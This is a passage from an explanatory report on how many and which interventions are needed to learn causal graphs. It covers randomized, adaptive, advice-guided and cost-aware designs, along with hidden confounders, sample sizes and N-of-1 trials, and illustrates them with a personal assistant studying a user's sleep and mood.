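With two at a time, for example, the agent can leave one variable alone, set 13 others once each in separate interventions, and set the remaining six twice each, each in a different pair of interventions. The agent can also achieve the 1 in the last row if the ten variables it sets happen to be every second one in the true order. That single intervention directs the link between every pair of neighbours, and the loop rule then directs the remaining links.

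For a person, the last row is much less attractive than it looks. The 20 variables might include bedtime, coffee, exercise, working hours and time with friends. Setting ten of them means randomizing each one independently for long enough to see the effects. The user might have to skip coffee, work late and see friends one day, then do the opposite the next. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, and the user would then face four more rounds with different sets of variables. If the agent numbers the variables from 0 to 19, the five interventions set 4, 8, 8, 10 and 10 variables, or 40 in all, compared with 19 when it sets one at a time. Few people would agree to live like this, and if they did, their behaviour would hardly be normal. Most of these results were developed for applications such as gene networks, where researchers can suppress many genes in a dish of cells without disturbing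 anyone.

### Choosing the variables by coin toss

When each experiment can intervene on many variables at once, the worst case assumes an opponent who knows the agent's plan and arranges the causal graph to defeat it. Hu, Li and Vetta, in *Randomized Experimental Design for Causal Graph Discovery*, point out that this assumption is unnatural because the causal relations exist before the experiments begin. They show that an agent can manage with far fewer experiments by randomly choosing which variables to intervene on.

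In the first intervention, the agent tosses a coin for each variable to decide whether to set it. This breaks the true causal order into runs of variables that are all set or all left alone. With eight variables, the pattern might be:

set, set, alone, set, alone, alone, alone, set

The intervention reveals the direction of every link between a variable that was set and one that was left alone. It also reveals the direction of links between different runs of the same kind. For example, the first variable causes the third and the third causes the fourth, so the first must cause the fourth. Only the links within a run remain undirected, and here those are 4 of the 28.

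The longest run in n tosses is typically about log₂ n. The agent can then use binary labels in all the runs at once, which takes about log₂ of the longest run's length, so the total number of interventions grows only like log log n. For 1,000 fully linked variables, the longest run is about ten, so around five interventions are enough, compared with ten for the best non-random method. For 20 variables, the saving is small because the longest run is usually four or five, so the total is three or four instead of five. Hu and colleagues prove that the log log n rate is the best possible in general, because some graphs made of separate fully linked groups require it.

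Randomization helps less when interventions have to be small. Shanmugam and colleagues give a random method that needs about (n/k) × log log k interventions of size k. Hu and colleagues report a proof by Eberhardt that the expected number still grows in proportion to n when each intervention changes only one variable. The average of 13 for 20 variables is an example. An assistant that makes one small change at a time will therefore need fewer interventions if it chooses them at random, but it cannot go below the lower bound of ten.

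### Checking a graph that someone proposes

These figures apply when every pair of variables is linked. When some links are missing, the agent often needs fewer interventions, and the number depends on which graph is true. A useful benchmark is the verification number, the smallest number of interventions that would confirm a proposed graph. An agent that has to find the graph itself can never use fewer, because it too must rule out all the alternatives.

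Choo and colleagues show how to calculate this number for single-variable interventions. They call an arrow "covered" if the variables at its two ends have the same parents, apart from the arrow itself. Reversing a covered arrow gives another graph in the same equivalence class, so observation can't determine its direction. To learn the direction, the agent needs an intervention that sets exactly one of the two variables. Choo and colleagues prove that once the agent has made such an intervention for every covered arrow, Meek's rules give the direction of all the other arrows.

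In the order U, S, M, the arrow from U to S is covered because neither variable has any other parent. The arrow from S to M is covered because U is a parent of both. The arrow from U to M is not covered, since S is a parent of M but not of U. S is an end of both covered arrows, so setting S alone confirms the order, and the verification number is 1. S is the same middle variable that the assistant would have needed luck to pick.

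A set of variables that includes at least one end of every covered arrow is called a vertex cover, and the verification number is the size of the smallest one. Finding a smallest vertex cover is very hard in general, but it is easy here because each variable has at most one covered arrow coming in, so the covered arrows form trees. If covered arrows ran into V from both A and B, then A and B would have to be parents of each other, which would make a loop, and causal graphs of this kind have none. For 20 fully linked variables, the covered arrows join each variable to the next in the order. Every second variable then makes a smallest vertex cover, so the verification number is 10.

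The agent cannot calculate the verification number in advance because it doesn't know the true graph, but it can use its log to narrow the range. Considering only the links whose direction is unknown, it counts the groups of fully linked variables that no other variable could join. If n variables form r such groups, the verification number is at most n − r, and *Universal Lower Bound for Learning Causal DAGs with Atomic Interventions* (2021) proves that it is at least (n − r)/2, rounded up. Twenty fully linked variables form one group, so the verification number is between 10 and 19. A chain of 20 variables, each linked only to its neighbours, has 19 groups of two, so the verification number is exactly 1.

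In simulations, this lower bound was sometimes about five times as high as an earlier one, but it is not exact. Choo and colleagues give an example with eight variables and four groups, where the bound is two interventions but the true minimum is three. Less is known about interventions on several variables. *A Closer Look at the Application of Causal Inference in Graph Representation* (2026) still describes an exact lower bound as difficult to calculate.

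### Searching step by step

Choo and colleagues also designed an adaptive search that comes fairly close to the verification number. It looks for a separator, which is a fully linked group of variables whose removal splits the rest into unconnected parts, each with at most half of all the variables. The agent sets each variable in the separator, applies Meek's rules, and repeats this in every part where some links still have no direction.

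Suppose an agent is studying nine variables in a person's life: four about work, four about home, and sleep. The work variables are all linked to each other and to sleep, and the home variables are linked in the same way, but no work variable is directly linked to a home variable. Sleep alone is a separator. Setting it reveals the direction of its eight links and leaves two separate problems with at most four variables each. An agent that started with a work variable could learn much less.

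The unresolved parts at least halve in size each round, so the search takes about log₂ n rounds. Confirming the order of a fully linked group of ω variables takes at least ω/2 interventions, rounded down, and a separator is always smaller than the largest such group in its part. Each round therefore uses at most twice the verification number, so the whole search needs at most about 2 × log₂ n times as many interventions as checking the true graph would. On synthetic graphs, the search used about as many interventions as the best competing methods and sometimes ran about ten times faster.

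No search can improve on the log n factor in general, as a chain shows. Suppose 15 variables form a chain and no two arrows point into the same variable. All the arrows then point away from a single source, which could be any of the 15. *Optimal Experiment Design for Causal Discovery from Fixed Number of Experiments* (Ghassami, Salehkaleybar and Kiyavash, 2017) proves that setting the source reveals every direction in a chain or any other branching tree. If someone names the right source, one intervention confirms it, so the verification number is 1. An agent that isn't told the source can start by setting the eighth variable and seeing which neighbour responds. If only the ninth does, the source is among the first seven, and the agent tries the fourth. Each step leaves at most half of the candidates, so the agent needs three interventions in the worst case. With 1,023 variables it needs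 nine, but the verification number is still 1.

The chain also shows how many interventions an adaptive design can save. If the agent has to choose all its single-variable interventions in advance, it must set one end of every link, which takes 7 interventions for 15 variables and 511 for 1,023.

An agent that can set many variables at once would need only one intervention to settle a chain, on every second variable. Hu and colleagues explain that only linked variables need different binary labels, so the number of interventions depends on the size of the largest fully linked group, not on the number of variables. In a chain, that group has two variables, so the labels need only one digit, which means one intervention. Twenty variables with no fully linked group larger than four would need two interventions instead of five.

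The drawback of adaptive designs is that each experiment has to wait for the previous one. Ghassami and colleagues therefore study agents that look at the log first and then choose a fixed number of interventions to run in parallel. In their example, E. coli cells all have the same gene network, so different cells can undergo different experiments at the same time. People are less alike, and an assistant trying to learn what affects one user's mood can study only that user, so it has little reason not to look at each result before choosing the next experiment.

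An agent may also stop before it has directed every link. In the chain of 15 variables, one intervention on the middle variable always directs at least 8 of the 14 links. Ghassami and colleagues choose interventions that leave the fewest links undirected on average, and their method can use prior beliefs about which variable is the source.

Some newer methods combine adaptive choice with larger interventions. *From Observation to Orientation* (2025) describes one that uses integer programming, a technique for optimizing yes-or-no choices, to choose which variables to set in each round. It then applies Meek's rules and repeats until every link has a direction. The paper proves that this process always ends, and compares methods by both the number of rounds and the total number of variables they set. When the experiments involve people, the number of rounds determines how long they last, while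 the total number of variables set is a better indication of how much they interfere.

### Typical graphs

Graphs in which every pair of variables is linked are the hardest case, and most large graphs are much easier. Hu and colleagues studied random graphs in which each pair of variables has the same chance of being linked. If this chance is at most 80% and the agent can set many variables at once, the expected number of interventions stays below a fixed limit no matter how many variables there are. Katz, Shanmugam and colleagues (2019) similarly found in *Size of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes in Random DAG Models* that the expected number of interventions needed to identify a random graph approaches a constant as the graph grows.

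This is because missing links help determine the directions of other links. When two unlinked variables both cause a third, observation reveals the direction of both arrows, and Meek's rules often then give the directions of further links. A large random graph contains very many such patterns. Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 graphs for each of 16 combinations of size and density, with up to 15,000 variables. After observation alone, the largest group of variables all linked to one another in unknown directions had nine members. No graph would have required more than five interventions, and nearly all would have required one or two.

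These averages assume well-chosen interventions. *Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) considers an agent with less control, which sets a random selection of variables, one at a time. The agent then looks for the causal order that best fits the results, and the paper studies the share of true arrows that this order reverses. The paper assumes that setting a variable noticeably changes everything downstream of it. This assumption is weaker than the usual faithfulness assumption and allows some hidden common causes.

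In dense graphs, where each pair of variables has a fixed chance of being linked, the expected number of backward arrows grows at most in proportion to the number of variables d. The total number of arrows grows like d², so the share that are backward falls towards zero. In sparse graphs, where each variable has only a few links on average, the total number of arrows also grows like d, so the expected share that are backward stays below a constant but need not fall to zero.

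An agent with one user faces one graph, so it also matters how far a single graph can be from the average. In sparse graphs, typical deviations shrink at a rate of (log d)/√d. Deviations also shrink in graphs with a few highly connected "hubs", as many real networks have, provided that the hubs are not too dominant. In the paper's simulations with 30 to 2,000 variables, the spread of the error rate narrowed as graphs grew, except in the graphs with the largest hubs. The simulations used an approximate search method, so they illustrate the theorems but do not directly test them.

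The results are encouraging for biologists with thousands of genes but much less useful for a personal assistant. Leaving aside constant factors, (log d)/√d is 0.17 for 2,000 variables but 0.67 for 20, which barely narrows down a share that must lie between 0 and 1. The agent in the simulations also set between a quarter and three quarters of all variables, or at least about 500 of the 2,000. An assistant's developers probably chose the variables in its log because they all seem related to the user's sleep or mood, so few links may be missing. With such a small and densely linked graph, the assistant should plan for something closer to the worst case.

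### Using advice that may be wrong

People usually have some idea of what affects their lives. The user might tell the assistant, "I only stay up talking to you when I'm already low, and then I don't get enough sleep." This suggests the order M, U, S, which the assistant can test by setting the middle variable, U. If only sleep changes, the user was right and one intervention was enough. Otherwise, the assistant needs at most one more, which is no worse than without advice. If people name the right middle variable 60% of the time, the expected number of interventions falls from 1.67 to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4.

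*Active causal structure learning with advice* (Choo, Gouleakis and Bhattacharyya, 2023) extends this idea to larger graphs. An agent receives a complete causal graph as advice. This graph must belong to the equivalence class that fits the observations but may otherwise be wrong. The agent first performs the interventions that would confirm the advised graph. The paper proves that verification numbers, the fewest interventions needed to confirm each graph, differ by at most a factor of two within an equivalence class. So even if the advice is worthless, this first step takes at most twice as many interventions as confirming the true graph would.

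If some links still have no direction, the agent searches among the neighbours of the variables it has set, then among the neighbours of those neighbours, and so on. It searches again only once the number of unresolved variables in the area has grown to the square of what it was at the last search, because many small searches could take more interventions than one large one. In a chain, this amounts to a binary search that starts from the adviser's guess and spreads outwards.

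The number of interventions is at most proportional to

max(1, log ψ) × verification number

where ψ measures how much of the graph the agent has to search because of errors in the advice. It is zero for perfect advice and never more than the number of variables. Good advice therefore removes the log n factor, while bad advice costs at most a constant factor more than having none.

Choo and colleagues tested the method on synthetic graphs. In one case, about 1.4 million graphs fitted the observations, and they tried 1,000 of them as advice. The method needed fewer interventions than a search without advice if the advised graph was better than roughly 40% of the possible graphs, so even mediocre advice can be useful. The method ignores how sure the adviser is, and Choo and colleagues point out that experts can be confident and wrong.

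An adviser may know only part of the graph. They might say that one variable does or doesn't cause another, or sort the variables into stages, where later stages cannot affect earlier ones. The guarantee then depends on the worst complete graph that agrees with the advice. Timing is a particularly reliable source of stages. If the assistant recorded mood at noon, that night's late session could not have affected it. This would narrow the six orders to three before any intervention.

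An agent can also use prior knowledge to exclude graphs altogether. Blondel describes an algorithm for which the number of interventions is bounded by the number of candidate graphs, so each exclusion lowers the bound. Excluding graphs makes sense when the knowledge is a fact about timing. It is riskier when the knowledge is someone's opinion, including the user's, because an agent that excludes the true graph may never consider it again. If the agent instead tests the graph that person favours first and keeps the others as candidates, it can still recover when the person is wrong.

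## Why experiments on people need more than the theory counts

The counts so far assume ideal interventions, unlimited data, no hidden common causes and a single system to study. Experiments on people meet none of these conditions, and each unmet condition makes the experiments longer or their results less certain.

### Hidden common causes

Suppose the assistant locks itself on random nights and the user's mood doesn't change. If there were no hidden common causes, mood would have to cause late use, because the two are correlated in the log. But if the user works rotating night shifts that the log doesn't record, the shifts may cause both late use and low mood, without either causing the other. To find out whether mood causes late use, the assistant would have to set mood as well and watch late use.

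An agent that allows for hidden causes must therefore test every pair of variables in both directions. *Efficient Intervention Design for Causal Discovery with Latents* (Addanki, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2020) shows that each pair needs one intervention that sets the first variable but not the second, and another that does the reverse. For 20 variables, ten interventions are enough if each variable gets a different five-digit binary label. For each digit position, one intervention sets the variables with a 1 there and another sets those with a 0. An agent that sets one variable at a time needs 20 interventions.

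These interventions show which variables influence which, but not whether the influence is direct. In the assistant's log, late use and mood are related even among days with equal sleep, which would prove a direct arrow if there were no hidden causes. But suppose late use affects mood only by shortening sleep, and night shifts, a hidden cause, both shorten sleep and lower mood. Among days with equally short sleep, those without late use are more likely to involve a night shift, so late use and mood are related even though no arrow joins them. To rule this out, the assistant has to set both late use and sleep in the same experiment and see whether mood still responds to late use.

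Addanki and colleagues call sleep a "p-collider" in such a case, meaning that two arrows meet at it on a path between the pair and that it directly or indirectly causes one of the pair. If no pair among n variables has more than τ p-colliders, their randomized method finds all the arrows between observed variables with a number of interventions proportional to (τ + 1) × log n. Finding the hidden common causes too takes up to n times as many. Since τ can be as large as n − 2, the total can grow faster than n².

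They also prove that for some graphs, any plan fixed in advance needs a number of interventions proportional to n just to find the arrows between observed variables, because it cannot rule out a hidden cause. A crude plan that achieves this rate is to randomize all the variables except one, record which of them affect the remaining one, and repeat this for each variable in turn. With 20 variables, this takes 20 interventions on 19 variables each, compared with five interventions on at most ten variables each in the ideal theory.

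When one variable directly causes another, the method detects a hidden common cause by comparing observational data with experimental data. The user's mood was low on 16% of the days when they happened to stay off the assistant. If late use and mood were the only recorded variables, and late use affected mood, a hidden common cause would make that percentage different on nights when the assistant locked itself. The method assumes that each hidden cause affects exactly two observed variables. Night shifts would violate this assumption if they affected late use, sleep and mood.

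A hidden cause can also conceal a real arrow. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (Soares, Koukorinis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that fits the assistant if the hidden variable is free time. Suppose one unit of free time directly raises late use by 0.8 and mood by 0.5, while one unit of late use lowers mood by 0.4. If free time and late use are each scaled to have variance 1, the covariance of late use and mood is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0. Late use and mood are then uncorrelated in the log, so an agent that experiments only on correlated variables would never test this pair, even though locking the assistant would improve the user's mood.

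The agent needs fewer interventions if it already knows the graph, including where the hidden causes act, and only has to learn the probabilities. In *Learning and Testing Causal Models with Interventions*, Acharya, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2018) prove that for n variables, a number of interventions proportional to log n is then enough, provided that each variable has few direct causes and hidden causes connect only small groups of variables. Some graphs require this many even if the agent chooses each intervention based on earlier results, and the number required grows exponentially with the size of the groups.

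However, each of these interventions uses about n²/ε⁴ samples, where n is the number of variables and ε is the largest error the agent accepts in any predicted probability. For three variables and an error of 0.1, this is 90,000 samples, or 246 years of daily mood reports. Testing whether a proposed model is right takes about n/ε² samples, or 300 days of reports. Both formulas are only a rough guide, because they leave out constants and logarithmic factors and give sample sizes that are sufficient but may not be necessary.

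### How much data one intervention takes

Most of the theory in the previous section avoids such numbers by assuming that the agent can tell without error whether two variables are independent. Acharya and colleagues object that this requires unlimited data. They add that measurement error or coarse categories can easily make variables look independent when they are not, or the reverse.

The standard calculation for a single comparison is much more modest. An experimenter divides people into two groups, treats one of them, and compares the averages. The effect size d is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. A common standard allows a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one, called the power. These correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors, so the number of people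 per group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

| Effect size | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.2 | 392 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 |
| 0.05 | 6,279 |

The methodology guide *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* calls an effect size of 0.5 medium and 0.2 small. Halving the effect size quadruples the number of people needed to detect it.

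The same reasoning gives the number of nights the assistant needs with one user. It can lock itself but cannot make the user stay up, so it compares locked nights with ordinary ones. The user is low after 35% of ordinary nights. If locking cuts this to 16%, the assistant needs about 79 nights of each kind, or five months in all. If sleep causes both late use and low mood, locking cuts it only to 25%. The assistant then needs 326 nights of each kind, or nearly two years in all, for what the theory counts as one intervention.

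Errors also accumulate. If an agent must detect ten separate effects, each with 80% power, it will find all ten only 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% of the time. It may then treat a missed effect as proof that an arrow points the other way, and Meek's rules will spread the mistake to other arrows.

### Deciding when to stop

An agent that doesn't know the size of an effect cannot calculate in advance how many nights it needs. If it tests for an effect every morning and stops at the first significant result, each test adds another chance of a false alarm, and the total risk is well above 5%. Fixed-confidence methods solve this by setting the acceptable risk of error first and letting the data determine how long the experiment lasts.

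Xu and Zhang (2026), in *FOCUS*, designed a method of this kind that starts without any data. In each round, the agent either observes or sets one variable, and receives one sample. It finds the causal model that fits best so far, and then the rival model that is hardest to distinguish from it. A rival has either a different graph or an arrow whose strength differs by at least ε. The agent favours interventions that would separate the two models, and stops when the evidence against even the closest rival passes a threshold. For any chosen δ, the method guarantees that

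P(the agent stops with the right graph and every arrow's strength within ε) ≥ 1 − δ

The expected number of rounds grows in proportion to log(1/δ) as the allowed risk of error, δ, becomes small, and no method can improve on this rate. Reducing that risk from 10% to 1% therefore roughly doubles the number of rounds. Xu and Zhang simulated 1,000 random graphs in each of five settings, with five to seven variables. In the setting they describe in detail, the method soon overtook random interventions and two other adaptive methods. It often found the right graph well before it had accurately estimated the strengths of the arrows.

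The guarantee requires every effect to be a weighted sum of its causes plus bell-shaped noise, with known limits on the weights and the noise. It also requires perfect interventions, independent samples and no hidden common causes. An earlier method by Elahi and colleagues handles categorical variables instead of weighted sums, but it assumes unlimited observational data and finds only the causal graph.

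Two features of the method would be unpleasant for a human subject. Xu and Zhang prove that the agent loses no information by using only the two most extreme permitted values of each variable, so their agent never tries a moderate one. With bedtimes, that could mean alternating between 9 p.m. and 3 a.m. The agent must also keep trying each option, at least about √t times in t rounds. With six variables, there are 13 options (two for each variable, plus observation), so the agent cycles through all of them for the first 169 rounds, however bad some turn out to be.

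### Interventions that miss their target

Locking an app is an unusually clean intervention. Most of what an assistant can do is more like sending a reminder, which is a soft intervention. It shifts a variable without cutting off the variable's usual causes, as a hard intervention would. A user who gets a reminder to go to bed may still lie awake after a bad day.

*Assessing Real-Time Moderation for Developing Adaptive Mobile Health Interventions for Medical Interns* (NeCamp, Sen and colleagues, 2020) shows how small the effects of reminders can be. It reports a micro-randomized trial, which randomizes each participant repeatedly. Every week for 26 weeks, an app randomly assigned each of 1,565 first-year doctors to messages about mood, activity or sleep, or to no messages. In a message week, it sent one on about half of the days. When a doctor had averaged five hours of sleep the previous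 week, sleep messages added about eight minutes a night, an effect size of 0.11.

A soft intervention can still reveal the direction of an arrow. If reminders directly affect only sleep, and mood then changes, sleep must affect mood. But the change in mood may be tiny. Suppose one standard deviation more sleep would improve mood by half a standard deviation. A reminder that increases sleep by 0.11 standard deviations would improve mood by only 0.055 standard deviations, and detecting this would take about 5,200 people per group.

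Reminders may also affect mood directly, by encouraging or annoying people. In the same trial, after a week with an average mood score of 3, sleep messages raised mood by an estimated 0.23 points, slightly more than the 0.19 from messages about mood. A few extra minutes of sleep seem unlikely to explain the whole increase. Philosophers and statisticians call an intervention "fat-handed" or off-target if it changes variables other than the intended one. Eronen (2018), in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, argues that psychological interventions are probably both fat-handed and soft, and that researchers had no conceptual tools for drawing causal conclusions from them.

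*Causal Discovery under Off-Target Interventions* (Choo, Shiragur and Uhler, 2024) gives a theory for part of this problem. It models each action as setting a random group of variables. Suppose a reminder sets sleep alone half the time, and sleep and mood together otherwise. The agent learns the direction of causation between them only when the reminder sets sleep alone, so it needs two reminders on average. If the reminder always set both, no number of reminders would reveal the direction.

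The verification number here is the expected number of actions needed to confirm the true graph. With n variables, any search needs a number of actions proportional to n times the verification number in the worst case. Choo and colleagues therefore compare their search with a weaker benchmark, the expected number of actions needed to confirm the hardest graph in the equivalence class. Their search needs at most about log⁴ n times as many. With natural logarithms, log⁴ n is about 80 for 20 variables and stays larger than n up to about 5,500 variables, so this guarantee is of little use for a problem as small as the assistant's.

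The theory also assumes that the agent knows the odds of each lottery and sees which variables it hit. For genes, laboratories have good estimates of the odds, and under further assumptions an agent can infer which variables were hit by checking which distributions changed. But when a person's mood improves after a reminder, an assistant cannot easily tell whether the reminder affected mood directly or through sleep.

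### People who compensate

An experiment can also miss a real effect because the person compensates for it. Someone who sleeps too little may drink more coffee the next day and feel much as usual. Short sleep then lowers mood directly and raises it through coffee. If the two effects cancel out, even a perfect intervention on sleep doesn't change mood. This violates faithfulness, the assumption that effects don't cancel out in this way.

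Causal effects with randomly chosen strengths would almost never cancel exactly, but *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler, 2026) points out that living things did not get their mechanisms at random. Evolution favours systems that keep important quantities stable by cancelling out disturbances. The paper's examples come from biochemistry, but people also deliberately regulate their mood and energy. The cancellation doesn't have to be exact either, since Soares and colleagues point out that no finite sample can distinguish an exact cancellation from a close enough one.

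Mazaheri and colleagues show that an agent can work with a much milder assumption. An intervention must visibly change any direct effect it can reach by only one path, as sleep reaches coffee. If the agent fixes the user's coffee and varies their sleep, it can see sleep's direct effect on mood. With hard interventions and no hidden common causes, the agent can find the whole graph this way, and the number of interventions is at most proportional to n². But it has to set several variables at once and deprive people of their usual ways of coping.

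### Variables that nobody can set

A more basic objection is that it is unclear what setting some variables would mean. *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* discusses the standard example, total cholesterol, which is the sum of one kind that protects against heart disease and another that promotes it. A doctor can reach the same total by changing either kind, with opposite effects on the heart, so "the effect of total cholesterol" has no single value.

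Mood seems to have the same problem. Good news, a long walk and three glasses of wine may all raise a user's mood score from 4 to 7, but they will affect that night's sleep very differently. Soares and colleagues write that variables in real data often have no clearly defined intervention.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, an intervention can be any causal process that comes from outside in the right way, even one that no person could carry out. A sunny morning could therefore count as an intervention on mood, which answers the complaint that nobody can set mood directly. But the effect of mood on sleep would still be ambiguous, because a sunny morning and good news could affect sleep differently even if they produced the same mood score.

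The assistant should define variables by the actions it can take, such as locking the app or sending a certain message, and treat mood only as an outcome. It loses nothing by doing this if there are no hidden common causes, because setting late use and sleep reveals the same causal directions as setting mood would. Hidden common causes may prevent it from ever learning whether low mood causes late use or something else causes both, but it can still learn how locking the app affects the user's mood.

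### Effects on one person

Even a precise answer about people in general may be wrong for a given user. Suppose that locking the assistant improves mood by 0.5 standard deviations for 70% of users and worsens it by the same amount for the other 30%, who lose their only company. The average effect is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.2 standard deviations. A trial with about 400 people per group would probably detect this benefit, but an agent that then locked the assistant for everyone would make 30% of its users worse off.

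Trying both conditions once on each person doesn't solve this, because one comparison cannot separate a person's response from their ordinary variation over time. *Digital N-of-1 trials and their application in experimental physiology* (Konigorski, Ried-Larsen and Schmid, 2026) reports that people who seem to respond to a treatment the first time often do not respond the second time. An N-of-1 trial therefore switches one person back and forth between treatments several times, usually in random order.

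The order of the conditions matters because people also change for reasons unrelated to the experiment. Suppose a user's mood is already improving by one point a week, and the assistant compares ordinary weeks (A) with locked weeks (B). Some orders would make locking look useful even if it has no effect.

| Order of weeks | Average from trend alone, A | Average from trend alone, B | Apparent effect of locking |
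|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, B | 0.5 | 2.5 | +2 |
| A, B, A, B | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| A, B, B, A | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The last order cancels a steady trend but not every pattern. For example, if the user works one weekend in four, that weekend always falls in the same condition, however often the assistant repeats the order. *N-of-1 trials in clinical research* warns that such cycles can also lead to wrong conclusions. Switching more often, in random order, makes such a coincidence less likely.

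Repeated measurement also removes the differences between people from the comparison, because each person serves as their own control. *Comparison of Aggregated N-of-1 Trials with Parallel and Crossover Randomized Controlled Trials* (Blackston, Chapple and colleagues, 2019) simulated 5,000 trials for each of several designs. When people differed little, a set of N-of-1 trials needed 30 people to reach 80% power, while an ordinary trial needed 150. When people differed a lot, 30 people were still enough for the N-of-1 trials, but the ordinary trial did not reach that power even with 200.

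The saving is smaller than it looks, because each of the 30 people went through six periods, for a total of 180, compared with 150 in the ordinary trial. N-of-1 trials place a heavier burden on fewer people, though these people also learn something about themselves. Konigorski and colleagues recommend more people and shorter trials if responses vary mostly between people, and fewer people and longer trials if they vary mostly within each person. An agent with many users can also combine their trials, so that each user's estimate uses data from the others.

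One person's response can also depend on when the agent acts, and micro-randomized trials are designed to detect this. For the doctors in the trial by NeCamp and colleagues, sleep messages helped after short nights but cut sleep by an estimated five minutes after a week averaging eight hours. Messages of any kind raised mood by 0.19 points after a week when mood averaged 3, and lowered it by 0.12 after a week when it averaged 9. NeCamp and colleagues suggest sending sleep messages only to people who averaged less than 6.9 hours the week before. The effects were small, and a second analysis suggested that messages after long sleep had no effect rather than a harmful one. These estimates also average over many people in the same state, so they do not show how any one doctor would respond.

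Users generally know which condition they are in, because an assistant can hardly be locked without their noticing. Konigorski and colleagues note that the measured effect then includes the effect of knowing the condition. This is not a problem if the user would also know about the lock in everyday use, but it makes the result less informative about sleep or mood in general.

In any design that switches treatments, one period can still affect the next, which is called carry-over. If the assistant tosses a coin every night, a locked night may follow three late ones, and the user will still be tired. Blackston and colleagues simulated a treatment that did nothing in its own period but raised the next outcome by 0.15 points. N-of-1 analyses that ignored carry-over produced a false alarm about 25% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. For comparison, the real effect in their main simulations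 was 0.25.

The usual remedy is a washout, a gap that lets the old effect fade before measurement resumes. The assistant could switch weekly instead of nightly and ignore the first two nights of each week, but its five-month experiment would then take more than seven months. *Bayesian Models for N-of-1 Trials* points out that ignoring early data requires untestable assumptions about how long carry-over lasts, and that a trial on one person with few switches provides little evidence about this. No washout is long enough if the experiment changes the user permanently, for example by breaking their habit of talking to the assistant at night.

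## Choosing experiments by cost and by what the decision needs

One intervention can last months, so it matters which variables an agent sets as well as how many. Sending someone to bed early on random nights disrupts their evenings, and perhaps their partner's, more than locking an app on those nights would. An agent can reduce the burden by preferring less disruptive experiments. It can often skip the more disruptive ones, because few decisions depend on the whole causal graph.

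### The cheapest plan that settles the graph

Kocaoglu, Dimakis and Vishwanath (2017), in *Cost-Optimal Learning of Causal Graphs*, give each variable v an intervention cost w(v), a number for what it takes to set it, including money, time and burden on the person. An intervention costs the sum of the costs of the variables it sets, and a plan costs the sum of its interventions:

cost of plan = Σ over interventions I of [ Σ over variables v in I of w(v) ]

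The agent fixes the plan in advance, and the plan must reveal the direction of every link that observation left undirected, whatever the true graph is. Kocaoglu and colleagues prove that a plan does this if and only if, for every such link, some intervention sets exactly one of its two variables. The agent can't rely on Meek's rules to direct an untested link, because the link's two variables may come first in the causal order, and then no other arrow helps to direct it.

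If the agent can run any number of interventions, a computer can find the cheapest plan in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of variables. The agent finds the group of variables with the highest total cost in which no two are linked, and never sets any of them. It sets every other variable once, and combines variables in one intervention only if they are not linked. In the earlier example of four work variables, four home variables and sleep, the agent can leave out the most expensive work variable and the most expensive home variable, since these are not linked. It can set the other seven in four interventions, one on sleep alone and three that each set one work variable and one home variable. If sleep costs more than the two omitted variables together, the agent should leave out sleep instead.

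Suppose that setting late use (U) costs the assistant 1 and setting sleep (S) costs it 8. Nobody can set mood (M) directly, so its cost is infinite. All three variables are linked, so a fixed plan can leave out only one, which has to be mood. The assistant sets late use in one intervention and sleep in another, for a total cost of 1 + 8 = 9.

An adaptive design needs fewer interventions on average because it can skip the second when the first settles the order. If all six orders are equally likely, there is a one in three chance that the first variable intervened on is in the middle, which settles the order.

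Starting with U: 1 + 2/3 × 8 = 19/3 ≈ 6.3

Starting with S: 8 + 2/3 × 1 = 26/3 ≈ 8.7

Both designs need 5/3 interventions on average, so the number of interventions is no reason to prefer either. Prior beliefs can change the expected costs, but with these prices they rarely change which order is best. Starting with sleep is cheaper only if sleep is more than eight times as likely as late use to be in the middle. Even if the user is 60% sure that sleep is in the middle and considers the other two equally likely, starting with late use costs 7.4 on average, compared with 8.4 for starting with sleep.

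These plans work only if there are no hidden common causes. If there may be some, the agent has to test each link by setting the variable at each end in turn, including mood. No finite budget would then be enough to determine the whole graph.

### Limits on the number of interventions

The cheapest plan can take a long time because it may use many small interventions. If the agent has to finish sooner, it must set some variables more than once. The cheapest fixed plans for 20 fully linked variables that each cost 1 are as follows.

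| Interventions allowed | Cost of the cheapest plan |
|---|---|
| 5 | 37 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 12 | 26 |
| 19 | 19 |

The cheapest plan gives the variables the binary labels with the fewest 1s, because each 1 means setting that variable once. With 20 variables and five interventions, for example, one variable has no 1s, five have one, ten have two and four have three.

In *Experimental Design for Cost-Aware Learning of Causal Graphs*, Lindgren, Kocaoglu and colleagues (2018) prove that the problem becomes NP-hard when some links are missing and the number of interventions is limited, even if every variable costs the same. No known algorithm solves all NP-hard problems of this kind in polynomial time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The earlier result is consistent with this because it allowed unlimited interventions.

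Lindgren and colleagues also show that a greedy method, after some rounding of the costs, produces a plan that costs at most slightly more than twice the minimum. The method repeatedly takes the most expensive group of unlinked variables and gives it the cheapest label left. The guarantee requires at least log₂ χ + log₂ log₂ n + 5 interventions, where n is the number of variables and χ is the size of the largest fully linked group. For 20 fully linked variables that means 12 interventions, although five would be enough to direct every link. In simulations the method was nearly optimal with only five interventions. On graphs with 10,000 variables it took 5 seconds, while an exact solver took 128.

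An assistant with a few variables can check every plan, so the hardness result matters little to it. The choice of prices matters more. Lindgren and colleagues cite a robot scientist that ran yeast experiments automatically and learned the same causal structure significantly more cheaply by taking the cost of materials into account.

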